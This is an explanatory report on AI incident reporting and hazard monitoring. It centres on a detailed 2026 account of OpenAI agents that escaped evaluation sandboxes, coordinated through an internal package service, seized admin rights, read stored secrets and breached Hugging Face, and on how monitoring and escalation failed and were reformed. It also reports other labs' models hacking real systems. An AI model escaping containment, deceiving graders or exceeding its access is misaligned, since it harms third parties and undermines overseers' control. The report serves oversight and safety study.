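# Self-reporting of safety incidents and monitoring of unregulated hazards in AI development

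## What counts as an incident, a hazard and a breach

Companies that build artificial intelligence usually learn of dangers in their own systems before anyone outside does. Self-reporting of safety incidents means sharing that knowledge with a regulator, other companies or the public. Monitoring of unregulated hazards means watching for signs of danger that no law, licence condition or published company commitment specifically addresses. Aviation and nuclear power have had reporting systems for decades, but AI developers are only starting, and the terms they use are not yet settled. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, still described "AI incident" as an emerging term.

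A company's duty to report an event to a regulator, and the regulator's power to punish the company, may depend on whether the event counts as an incident, a hazard or a breach.

### One event under several names

In an invented example, a company is testing an unreleased model on a programming task. The model runs in a sandbox, a computing environment that should be sealed off from all other systems. But someone has misconfigured a network rule and left a password in a text file. The model finds the password while looking for a piece of software, logs in to a server where another team keeps its work, lists the files there and goes back to its task. An engineer notices the login in the records the next morning. The model copied and changed nothing, and nobody was harmed.

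A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not anything has happened yet. The faulty network rule was a hazard, and so was the model's tendency to use any password it found. An incident is an event that caused harm or could have. The login was a near miss, which is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. A breach is a failure to comply with a law, a licence condition or a binding commitment. Nobody can tell from the login records alone whether there was a breach, because that depends on what the company had bound itself to do.

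| Facts | Name |
|---|---|
| The model tends to use any password it finds, but no test has yet given it one | Hazard |
| The model logs in and changes nothing | Near miss, and so an incident |
| The model deletes files that the other team needed | Incident with harm |
| The model logs in and changes nothing, and a binding commitment required a sealed sandbox | Near miss and breach |
| The company skips a sandbox check that the law requires, and the sandbox happens to be sound | Breach without an incident |

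An action can be dangerous without breaking a law, and the reverse is also possible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol. The release clearly poses a risk and violates company policy, but it may not violate any law.

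Other organisations and laws define incidents differently. The OECD's definition of an AI incident requires actual harm, so the login would not count. It would probably be an "AI hazard", a category that includes events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The European Union's AI Act also limits "serious incidents" mainly to cases of actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts "near harm" and could include the login if somebody reported it. AIAAIC, another public repository, counts only events that become public, so the login would not qualify if the company kept it private. California and New York require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which must involve harm except in certain cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls.

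Older industries mostly count near misses as incidents. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require investigators to examine them without assigning blame. The OECD also counts near misses as incidents in its guidance on chemical accidents, so its narrower definition for AI appears to be a choice.

How to count incidents is another problem, which Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved. If the company runs forty copies of the test at once and the model makes the same login in each, that could count as forty incidents or one. A regulator would need to know which counting method each company used to compare their totals.

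The example is also hard to classify as either safety or security. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security reporting for AI agents, distinguishes safety work, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security work, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. Security reports are usually designed for cases with an attacker and a victim. Here the company owns both the intruder and the server, and no person meant any harm, so a form with questions about the attacker would be hard to fill in.

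### The sequence from hazard to harm

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) is the fullest attempt to put these terms in order. It describes four stages. The first is a hazard, meaning conditions or capabilities in a system that enable it to cause harm. The second is when the hazard meets an environment in which it could cause harm, which the paper calls a "situation", though "exposure" is plainer. The third is a near miss, and the last is the harm event. In the example, the model's readiness to use stray passwords is the hazard, exposure begins when the company starts the test in a leaky sandbox, and the login is the near miss. If the model had deleted the other team's files, that would have been the harm event.

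Wei and Heim group hazards and exposures together as "issues", which are states of affairs, and reserve "incident" for the two kinds of event. The distinction matters because people find issues and incidents by different methods. Incidents leave traces, such as a login record or an angry colleague. Somebody has to look for a hazard that has not yet produced even a near miss, because it leaves no such traces. They might do this by red-teaming (attacking the system on purpose to see how it fails) or by testing the model for particular abilities. A company that only investigates incidents will miss every hazard that has not yet led to one.

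The definition of a near miss does not clearly cover a model that stops on its own. Wei and Heim say that harm was avoided "generally" because of circumstances beyond the system's control, and their example is a political deepfake that social media platforms remove before it spreads. In the invented case, nothing outside the model stopped it from deleting files, and it simply went back to work. Whether that is reassuring or alarming depends on why it stopped, which the login record does not show. The word "generally" leaves room to count the login as a near miss, which seems sensible because the company cannot rely on the same luck next time.

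Near misses are worth collecting largely because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as frequent as harm events. These figures come from medicine, and the hospital percentages cover only the incidents staff chose to report, so they are a poor guide to the ratio in AI. Nobody has a good figure for AI, where Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses.

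### Why learning and accountability need separate systems

A reporting system needs more than a definition of what to report. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and medicine, and came out with seven dimensions on which such systems differ:

- the policy goal, which is either learning from events or holding somebody accountable for them;
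- the actors who submit reports and those who receive them;
- the type of incident: safety, rights or security;
- the level of risk materialisation, meaning how far along the sequence from hazard to harm an event must be;
- enforcement, which may be voluntary or mandatory;
- the anonymity of the reporter, who may be named openly, known only to some trusted party, or known to nobody;
- the action that follows a report, from sharing or publishing the information to an investigation or a penalty.

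Proposals for AI often do not address several of these. Of the 30 articles that Wei and Heim coded, only three discussed all seven, and 21 did not mention anonymity.

A reporting system's goal shapes most of its other design choices. The engineer who found the login could help other developers by describing exactly how it happened, including the careless colleague and the forgotten password, but the same description could give a regulator grounds to fine her employer. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two aims call for opposite designs. Learning depends on people volunteering embarrassing details, which they do more readily when the recipient can't punish them and keeps their names private. To hold anyone accountable, the recipient must know who was responsible and have the power to act. An agency that levies fines will therefore receive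 few voluntary reports.

In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports if courts could not obtain them. The survey recorded what physicians said they would do, not what they did, but it is consistent with a worse effect that Wei and Heim also describe. Firms that expect a lawsuit may deliberately keep thinner records, which leaves even their own staff with less to learn from. Secrecy can also hinder investigations, because an investigator who receives an anonymous report cannot contact the sender to ask what happened next.

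The usual answer is to build more than one system. In American aviation, NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects reports from aviation staff, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keeps the power to enforce the rules. People who report incidents trust an agency like NASA more than a regulator. Such an agency also has less reason to avoid hearing bad news, since many incident reports can make a regulator look negligent.

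The separation between learning and accountability is not absolute, though. Wei and Heim class two of the FAA's programmes for its own staff as learning systems even though regulatory action can follow a report, and they accept that the two aims may not be mutually exclusive in every system. The evidence supports the view that a single channel can serve both aims only if the people using it have firm assurances about when a report can be used against them.

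### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, divides the work into information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it complains that people use these three terms interchangeably and build bad systems as a result.

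Information sharing is a continuing exchange in which developers, researchers, governments and others all give and receive information, usually by choice and before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a one-way, formal notice to a public authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering. In the example, the engineer's team responds when it closes the network path and cancels the password. The company reports the incident if it notifies a regulator, and it shares information if it warns other developers that models will use passwords left accessible to them.

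The Forum therefore thinks near misses and other early signs mostly belong in voluntary sharing, with compulsory reports reserved for events that pass a precise threshold. It argues that broad triggers would make serious cases harder to find among trivial ones, and that companies would tell each other less if taking part in a sharing group could create a legal duty to report. Both concerns are reasonable, and Wei and Heim also observe that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. They add that such systems could be mandatory, provided that no one is punished for reporting their own near miss, but the Forum's brief does not explore that option.

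It also matters that this argument comes from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies that would have to file the reports. The sharing agreement they signed in March 2025 began as a pilot among themselves and left the question of government partners for later. In May 2026 the Forum told a workshop at the US standards agency NIST that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting. If companies report near misses only through a channel like this, five competitors might learn of the login while no public authority does.

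### Safety frameworks and what outsiders cannot see

A developer's safety framework is its main public statement of what it will watch for, and describes how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the current highest capability, began writing these frameworks voluntarily. California now requires the large ones to publish a framework and update it every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). A framework can turn a hazard into a regulated one. If the company in the example had published a commitment to keep test models away from its other servers, the faulty network rule would fall under that commitment. If no such commitment or law covers the rule, it is an unregulated hazard.

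Outsiders have few ways to check how well a company follows its framework. Bommasani and colleagues draw on a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on what they made public. The developers averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about measures against them. The index is old, and it measures publication, so a government with private access could know more than the scores suggest. But it mostly covers models that people can use, and outsiders can learn less about unreleased ones. Thousands of outside researchers can test a released model, and users run into its faults. Before release, only the developer's staff and the testers they invite can test it, and the developer holds the records.

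Even the victim of an incident may not know where it came from. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that when OpenAI models broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

Many reporting proposals would do little about this because they cover only what happens after release. Bommasani and colleagues warn of risks during training and during a company's internal use of a model, yet the reporting system they recommend collects events after deployment, so it would miss the invented login. Wei and Heim deliberately include earlier events because, they argue, a model acting on its own could cause harm before anyone releases it.

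The engineer's company knows something that nobody else can find out, and what it should do next depends on whether it broke a rule. If it did, it can consider self-disclosure, which means telling an authority about its own breach, usually in return for a lower penalty. If it did not, others must rely on hazard monitoring to learn of the danger. Hazard monitoring is the routine collection and search of data for signs of danger, whether or not anyone broke a rule. How do self-disclosure and hazard monitoring differ in what they reveal and what they require of the company? And should laws and safety frameworks cover hazards they do not name, such as an AI system's unforeseen tendency to pick up stray passwords?

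## Monitoring inside an AI company, from first alert to decision

After the engineer in the invented example finds the stray login, somebody has to judge whether it matters, and somebody with the authority to stop the test has to hear about it. It would also help to know whether another team has seen a model do the same thing. A company can fail at any of these points. It may not monitor the activity at all, or the first person to read the alert may think it's harmless. That person may recognize the danger but not know who can stop the test. Two teams may each have part of the evidence and never share it.

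Escalation means passing a warning to people with the authority to stop the activity. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 describes a failure of escalation in unusual detail, with many of the times given to the minute. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 after OpenAI staff had seen several warnings, and the company learned of its own part only after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. The report is OpenAI's account of its own failure, although two outside research groups, METR (2026) and Redwood Research, separately reviewed how the models behaved.

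### What a company can watch

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Its work leaves ordinary computer records, such as logins, network connections and account changes, which security tools search for signs of an intruder. The agent also produces a chain of thought, the text it generates as it works towards its next action. A second model can read that text alongside the list of actions and flag signs of cheating, deception or attempts to leave the sandbox. In the invented example, the chain of thought might have shown why the model went back to its task, which the login records could not.

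This only works while models write down what they are about to do. OpenAI found that the models in the July incident were highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the software that graded them, and none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors read. Later models may be less open. OpenAI now tests how easy each model is to monitor, both during training and before release, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

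Before July, OpenAI monitored the chain of thought in only some of its work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company concentrated on the activities it considered riskiest, which were its largest runs of reinforcement learning (a training method that rewards a model for completing tasks) and its staff's use of its best models. It did not monitor the chain of thought in the evaluations that led to the breach.

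Those evaluations used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking because they would have hidden how capable the model was. This reason doesn't explain the missing monitors, since a monitor can read and report activity without affecting the score.

OpenAI also had a clue about where to look. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join in. A company that can't monitor everything could start with long runs at tasks that no model has solved.

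### Warnings in May and June

In May 2026, some agents that OpenAI was training faced tasks that depended on files they could not reach. On 12 May, one of them left a note on Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board for agents that OpenAI had intended to work separately. On 26 May, agents also reached the internet without permission.

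At around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access, the two behaviours that later made the July breach possible. OpenAI did not name the team in its report or describe what the team did with this information. The leaders who ran the response to the first July incident did not know about the message board.

The delay was especially harmful because the models were still in training. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns a reward, including behaviour the developer never wanted. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack and found that, as training went on, agents had probed its systems more often and had increasingly shared data they should not have shared. Some of the probing had earned rewards, so by letting the runs continue, OpenAI was in effect training the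 model to do more of it.

The next warning came on Saturday 27 June, when a security tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections, inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

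OpenAI gave no reason for that advice. Perhaps an alert about hacking seemed normal, since ExploitGym asks models to hack. But the responders had already found agents cooperating through a software download service, which was not part of the test. More seriously, agents had gained administrator rights over the service the day before, and responders found no evidence of this until 5 July.

### The outage and the restart

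Heavy use by the agents put Artifactory out of action late on 4 July. Monitoring raised an alert the next day, and the responders found an unauthorised administrator account. They quickly opened a security incident, took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. OpenAI also told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw the agents had used.

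However, the leaders responsible for the response misjudged what they were repairing. OpenAI acknowledged in a summary accompanying the technical report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that the wider implications "were not yet understood". The leaders did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered, and the rebuild erased the board only as a side effect. The hazard remained after they had dealt with the incident, because the models still tended to look for ways out.

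OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon.

By then OpenAI's staff collectively had most of the information they needed. One team had seen the message board and the internet access in May. The on-call responders had connected the board to ExploitGym in June, and the July responders had found that agents could take over a shared service. Nobody appears to have put these facts together in time. OpenAI says this was partly because the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security. The invented login was hard to classify for the same reason.

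### From the breach to the disclosure

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's chronology lists no internal alert on those days. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

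OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, about 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where the company is based. The security tool had flagged unusual account activity involving Artifactory, and at first nothing pointed to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors, which left the monitoring system itself exposed.

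Responders found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored outside the company. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already cancelled two of the same credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies had to compare evidence to establish that they were probably looking at the same event.

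OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. The announcement credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally, but did not mention the observation in May or the alert in June. OpenAI published both details five weeks later.

A company needs a complete list of where a model is running to shut it down reliably. In this case, shutting down the models took longer than deciding to do so. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. They then found another version with a small amount of traffic and shut it down on 29 July.

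OpenAI's two publications of 26 August differ slightly on how far the company was at fault. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary says they "should have". For 27 June at least, "should have" seems right, because the people responsible for responding had traced the activity to its source and let it continue.

### Faster alerts and a default to pause

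In August, OpenAI announced reforms that made chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach. For Astra, a stronger model then in development, the requirement covers every use with tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for the monitoring.

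OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying activity. The most severe alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This new rule makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the responders apparently needed a reason to stop the run. Paging staff at any hour also matters because the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at a weekend.

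If staff had met these targets on 19 July, they would have paused the activity by about 13:03, before agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. But that alert came from a general security tool, and staff couldn't pause the activity until they had identified it. They connected the alert to ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is therefore building tools to find and halt evaluations by task, agent or type of workload.

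The company also promised a new escalation protocol to add to its existing response plan for safety incidents. The protocol will set severity-based triggers, such as attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security controls. It will cover warnings from employees as well as from automated monitors. Had it been in place in May, the team that saw the message board would have had a rule to follow.

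The protocol will also specify which teams must take part in a response, and who may pause the work, isolate systems, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Approval to restart is easy to overlook, but restarting the evaluations on 7 July did as much damage as letting the run continue on 27 June, even though a serious investigation had come first. In August much of this was still a plan, and OpenAI's earlier response plan had not prevented the breach, so the new rules will need testing in practice.

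Bigger decisions follow a slower route. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This process may suit a decision about releasing a model, but it is too slow to be much use to an on-call engineer handling an alert at the weekend.

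The framework did play a part in August. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have reached the framework's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and it announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed the company to pausing at that level, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI had no such threshold for agents leaving notes for one another, which continued for about ten weeks with one short break. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face breach as a reason for the slowdown.

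### Would the new monitoring have worked?

OpenAI claims that its August monitoring system, had it been running in July, would have flagged the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, also argues that reasonable monitoring would have caught the activity, because the models hardly hid it. Both are probably right about detection. One agent's chain of thought described the messages on the board as "clearly infrastructure hacking", and a monitor would not need to be very sophisticated to flag that.

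But OpenAI ran this test with hindsight. During its investigation, it adjusted its monitors to catch more of the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident, so a good result on the same incident is weak evidence of how they would do on a new one. OpenAI also did not give a false alarm rate with the claim. If every severe alert can halt an expensive training run, staff who receive many false ones will be under pressure to dismiss them quickly. Even METR, which investigated afterwards, had trouble because it had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts.

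The claim also leaves out how staff respond to alerts. They had been warned in late May, about six weeks before the breach, and again on 27 June, two weeks before it. On OpenAI's own figures, the new system guarantees only "more than a day" of notice, which is less than staff had and did not use, although a monitor running since May might have raised the alarm much earlier.

OpenAI's new monitoring had a fairer test on Sunday 20 September, in an incident that nobody had prepared it for. An agent in a training run was working with a stored copy of the web and should have had no access to the live internet, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run still continued for about two and a half hours. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training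 After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) both report that an automatic shutdown had failed.

| Interval | July breach | Target set in August | 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| From internet access to an alert that led to a halt | 11 days | 30 minutes after monitors surface the activity | Under 15 minutes |
| From alert to halt | Over 5.5 hours | 30 minutes after the page, unless staff show a false alarm | About 2.5 hours |

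OpenAI had improved greatly at detecting incidents but much less at stopping the work. Before the September run, it prepared a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its case rested on two assumptions: the model could not reach the live internet, and monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second held. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) describes the security upgrades made after July as insufficient.

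OpenAI responded much more cautiously than it had in July, when it restarted evaluations two days after opening a security incident. This time it stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October, looked for the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company said it was still working towards full safety cases of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

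### A central switch

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping its AI workloads. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company contains its models from training to release. 日本時事新聞 reports that Control Room can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to put a stop function in a program. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which occurs because the system stores permissions for a short time. If Control Room itself fails, frontier models in research stop producing output.

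This should fix part of what went wrong in September, but the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. On 27 June nobody gave one, and on 19 July responders began stopping the runs more than five hours after the alert. OpenAI has removed the human decision in one clear case. When monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet, the system automatically halts the work and calls security staff. OpenAI also trains agents to cooperate and sometimes wants them to communicate, so a similar rule is harder to write for agents that leave each other notes, and somebody still has to judge those cases.

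Nearly all the performance figures for these systems come from OpenAI. That may change, because OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced that four outside groups, including Apollo Research and Goodfire, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

### Models that staff use at work

Developers also use their own unreleased models for everyday work, where a sandbox is little help. At OpenAI, a model at this stage can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and some of its internal systems. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company regards this as a major increase in danger and relies more on monitoring and on the model's own good behaviour. OpenAI requires tests of both before staff can use a model outside the sandbox. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) confirms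 that the company now monitors all internal uses that involve tools. At this stage it looks especially for models sending confidential data where it should not go.

Staff use can reveal hazards that formal tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that a limited number of employees tried. It failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. The company then built a monitor that follows the whole session, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something the user has forbidden. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. The user knows best what the task requires but is not a neutral judge, because they also want it finished. OpenAI checked this monitor by replaying a small set of past cases, so the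 same doubts about hindsight apply.

OpenAI published that description on 20 July, the day its responders traced the Hugging Face credentials. The company was already worried about what its models might do in long sessions with its own staff, but it had not given its tests the same attention.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta acknowledged, in the weeks after the breach, that their models, too, had hacked real systems during tests before release. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a page from Rep. Lieu's office, attributes the access in Meta's case to a mistake by an independent company testing the model. When a contractor runs the test, the first signs of trouble may appear only in the contractor's records, where the developer will not see them unless its monitoring covers the contractor's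 systems or the contractor agrees to pass warnings on.

OpenAI slowed some of its training, while Anthropic, according to The Next Web, said it did not need to slow down. This difference does not show which company monitors its models better, because a company that announces a pause may have weaker controls, more dangerous models or a lower tolerance for risk.

A company with good internal monitoring may still not tell outsiders what it finds. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged not disclosing an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Independent researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had previously received about 20 edits in a decade. OpenAI has since adopted a disclosure policy that lets any employee propose an incident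 for publication. If staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

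## Searching for hazards when no rule has been broken

Many hazards never set off an alert. In July 2026, the frontier developer Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations. It found out only because it reviewed old records. Airlines, nuclear plants and drug regulators routinely monitor for hazards this way.

### Flight data monitoring

Airlines have many reasons to learn from routine flights instead of waiting for accidents, as specialists argued in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004). FOQA (flight operational quality assurance) is the American name for flight data monitoring.

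A modern airliner records hundreds, sometimes thousands, of measurements, including airspeed, altitude, engine power and control positions, many of them at least once a second. The "black box" keeps a copy for accident investigators, and airlines usually store another on a recorder that is easy to download, so that analysts can study every flight.

Software then compares each flight with limits that the airline has chosen. Analysts call it an exceedance when a flight goes outside one of these limits, for example by descending faster than 1,000 feet a minute when the plane is less than 1,000 feet above the runway. The airline can set its limits well inside what the law or the manufacturer allows, so that it can spot flights getting closer to danger. It can also learn from flights that stay within every limit. If planes are touching down a little further along a particular runway each month,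 the airline can see the trend in the average before a plane runs off the end.

An exceedance may have an innocent explanation, such as a faulty sensor or a gust of wind. Analysts first discard the bad data. They don't see the pilots' names, so if they need to know what the crew was thinking, they ask a gatekeeper, usually a pilot whom the union has approved, who alone can match a flight to its crew. The gatekeeper calls the pilots and passes on their explanation without identifying them. If several crews made the same steep approach because air traffic controllers had kept them too high, the airline should talk to the controllers, since retraining the pilots wouldn't help.

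Pilots and airlines wanted legal protection before they would accept this monitoring. People worried that the FAA or their employers would use the data to punish them, or that the press would get it. Money was not the main obstacle, since the FAA estimated in the 1990s that a programme covering 50 aircraft would cost about $760,000 a year and save about $1.65 million. The Flight Safety Foundation describes about ten years of discussion and rule-making before the FAA issued its guidance in 2004.

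Under a federal rule, the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the agency does not use data from an approved programme to take enforcement action against the airline or its staff, except over criminal or deliberate acts. The FAA can still act on the same conduct if it has other evidence, such as radar. The data are also shielded from public disclosure. American airlines can choose whether to run a programme, but only FAA-approved programmes get these protections. In return, according to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), the agency receives combined data without names, which it uses to follow national trends.

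At one small Learjet operator, exceedances fell significantly after pilots began to receive quarterly feedback. This is good evidence that monitoring changes how people fly, but weaker evidence that it prevents accidents, because a single operator has too few accidents to measure an effect.

The Nigerian Civil Aviation Authority's *Flight Data Analysis Programme (FDAP)* (2019), a guide for aviation inspectors, treats recorded flight data as a complement to incident reports. A recording can reveal a poor landing approach that the crew did not think worth reporting, but only the crew can explain that they were tired or had misread a chart.

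### Corrective action at nuclear plants

A nuclear plant relies much more on written reports from its workers. Its corrective action programme is a database of problems with a deliberately low threshold for entry. Workers should report a wrong label, a confusing step in a procedure or a white crust on a valve, even if they don't know whether it matters. A single plant can collect thousands of entries a year, most of which concern nothing illegal.

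Suppose a worker reports the crust. A supervisor on shift first checks whether the valve can still do its job and whether the plant must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. A group of managers then ranks the report by importance and assigns it to someone. If the problem is minor, that person has the valve cleaned or repaired and closes the report. A more serious problem calls for a short inquiry into the likely cause. For the most serious ones, a team may spend weeks on a root cause analysis, which traces the problem to the weaknesses in design, training or management that allowed it. The plant later checks whether the remedy worked.

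Staff also code each entry by system and type of fault, and they count the codes from time to time. Ten crusted valves in a year might prompt an inquiry that one valve would not. But the codes mostly describe where a problem appeared, so if one leak dirties a fan, clogs a filter and stains a steel lid, the database may list three small problems under three headings, each with a different owner.

### The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse

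Something much like this happened at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio. Its cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If such water leaks onto hot carbon steel, the acid can concentrate and corrode the metal. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel found a cavity beside it, roughly seven inches long and five inches wide. The acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only the lid's stainless-steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, to hold back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the lining, which was not designed for that purpose, had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water rapidly, and the plant would have depended on its emergency systems to keep the core from overheating.

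Signs of the leak had accumulated for years. From late 1998, boric acid coated the air coolers in the reactor building, and staff cleaned them 17 times in about six months. In 1999 the filters on the radiation monitors began to clog with fine particles, which a laboratory identified as iron oxide, or rust. Staff had to change the filters more and more often, and by late 2001 they were changing them every day or two. The reactor was also losing slightly more water than before, and nobody could say where. During the refuelling shutdown of 2000, staff found hardened, rust-coloured boric acid on the lid itself. They blamed leaking joints above it, removed some of the deposit and restarted the reactor.

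Each response made some sense. The joints had leaked before, and some of the early fouling had come from a different leak, which staff repaired in 1999. Staff had logged the problems, so in a narrow sense the programme was working. But they treated the coolers, the filters and the lid as separate maintenance jobs, and nobody established the source of both the acid and the rust. OpenAI's responders made a similar mistake in July 2026 when they rebuilt a disabled service without understanding why agents had been leaving messages on it.

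Davis-Besse seemed to be within its legal limits on leakage. The plant was allowed to lose up to one gallon of water a minute through leaks of unknown origin, and by 2000 it was losing much less. However, the rules allowed no leakage through the metal of the vessel or its nozzles, so the plant was almost certainly in breach for years without realising it. A company can't disclose a breach it hasn't recognised, and this one could have been recognised only by investigating a hazard.

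The NRC shared some of the blame, since its inspectors knew about several of the symptoms. In late 2001, after another plant had found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the NRC let Davis-Besse run about six weeks past the date by which it had wanted the plant inspected. The reactor stayed shut for two years after the damage at Davis-Besse was discovered.

### Finding signals in reports about medicines

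A doctor who sees one patient with liver failure usually can't tell whether a new drug caused it. Drug regulators therefore collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, and search them for drugs and reactions that appear together unusually often. They call such a pairing a signal.

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is a simple measure that compares how common a reaction is among reports about one drug with how common it is among reports about all other drugs. The numbers below are invented.

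| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 20 | b = 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 | 100,000 |

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (20/400) / (1,000/100,000) = 0.05 / 0.01 = 5

Liver failure makes up 5% of the reports about the new drug but only 1% of the reports about other drugs, which gives a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 5. The statistician Stephen Evans and two colleagues proposed the usual criteria for a signal in 2001: at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the report counts depart from what one would expect if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. Chance alone would produce a value of 4 or more about one time in 20. The value here is about 59, so liver failure easily qualifies as a signal for the new drug.

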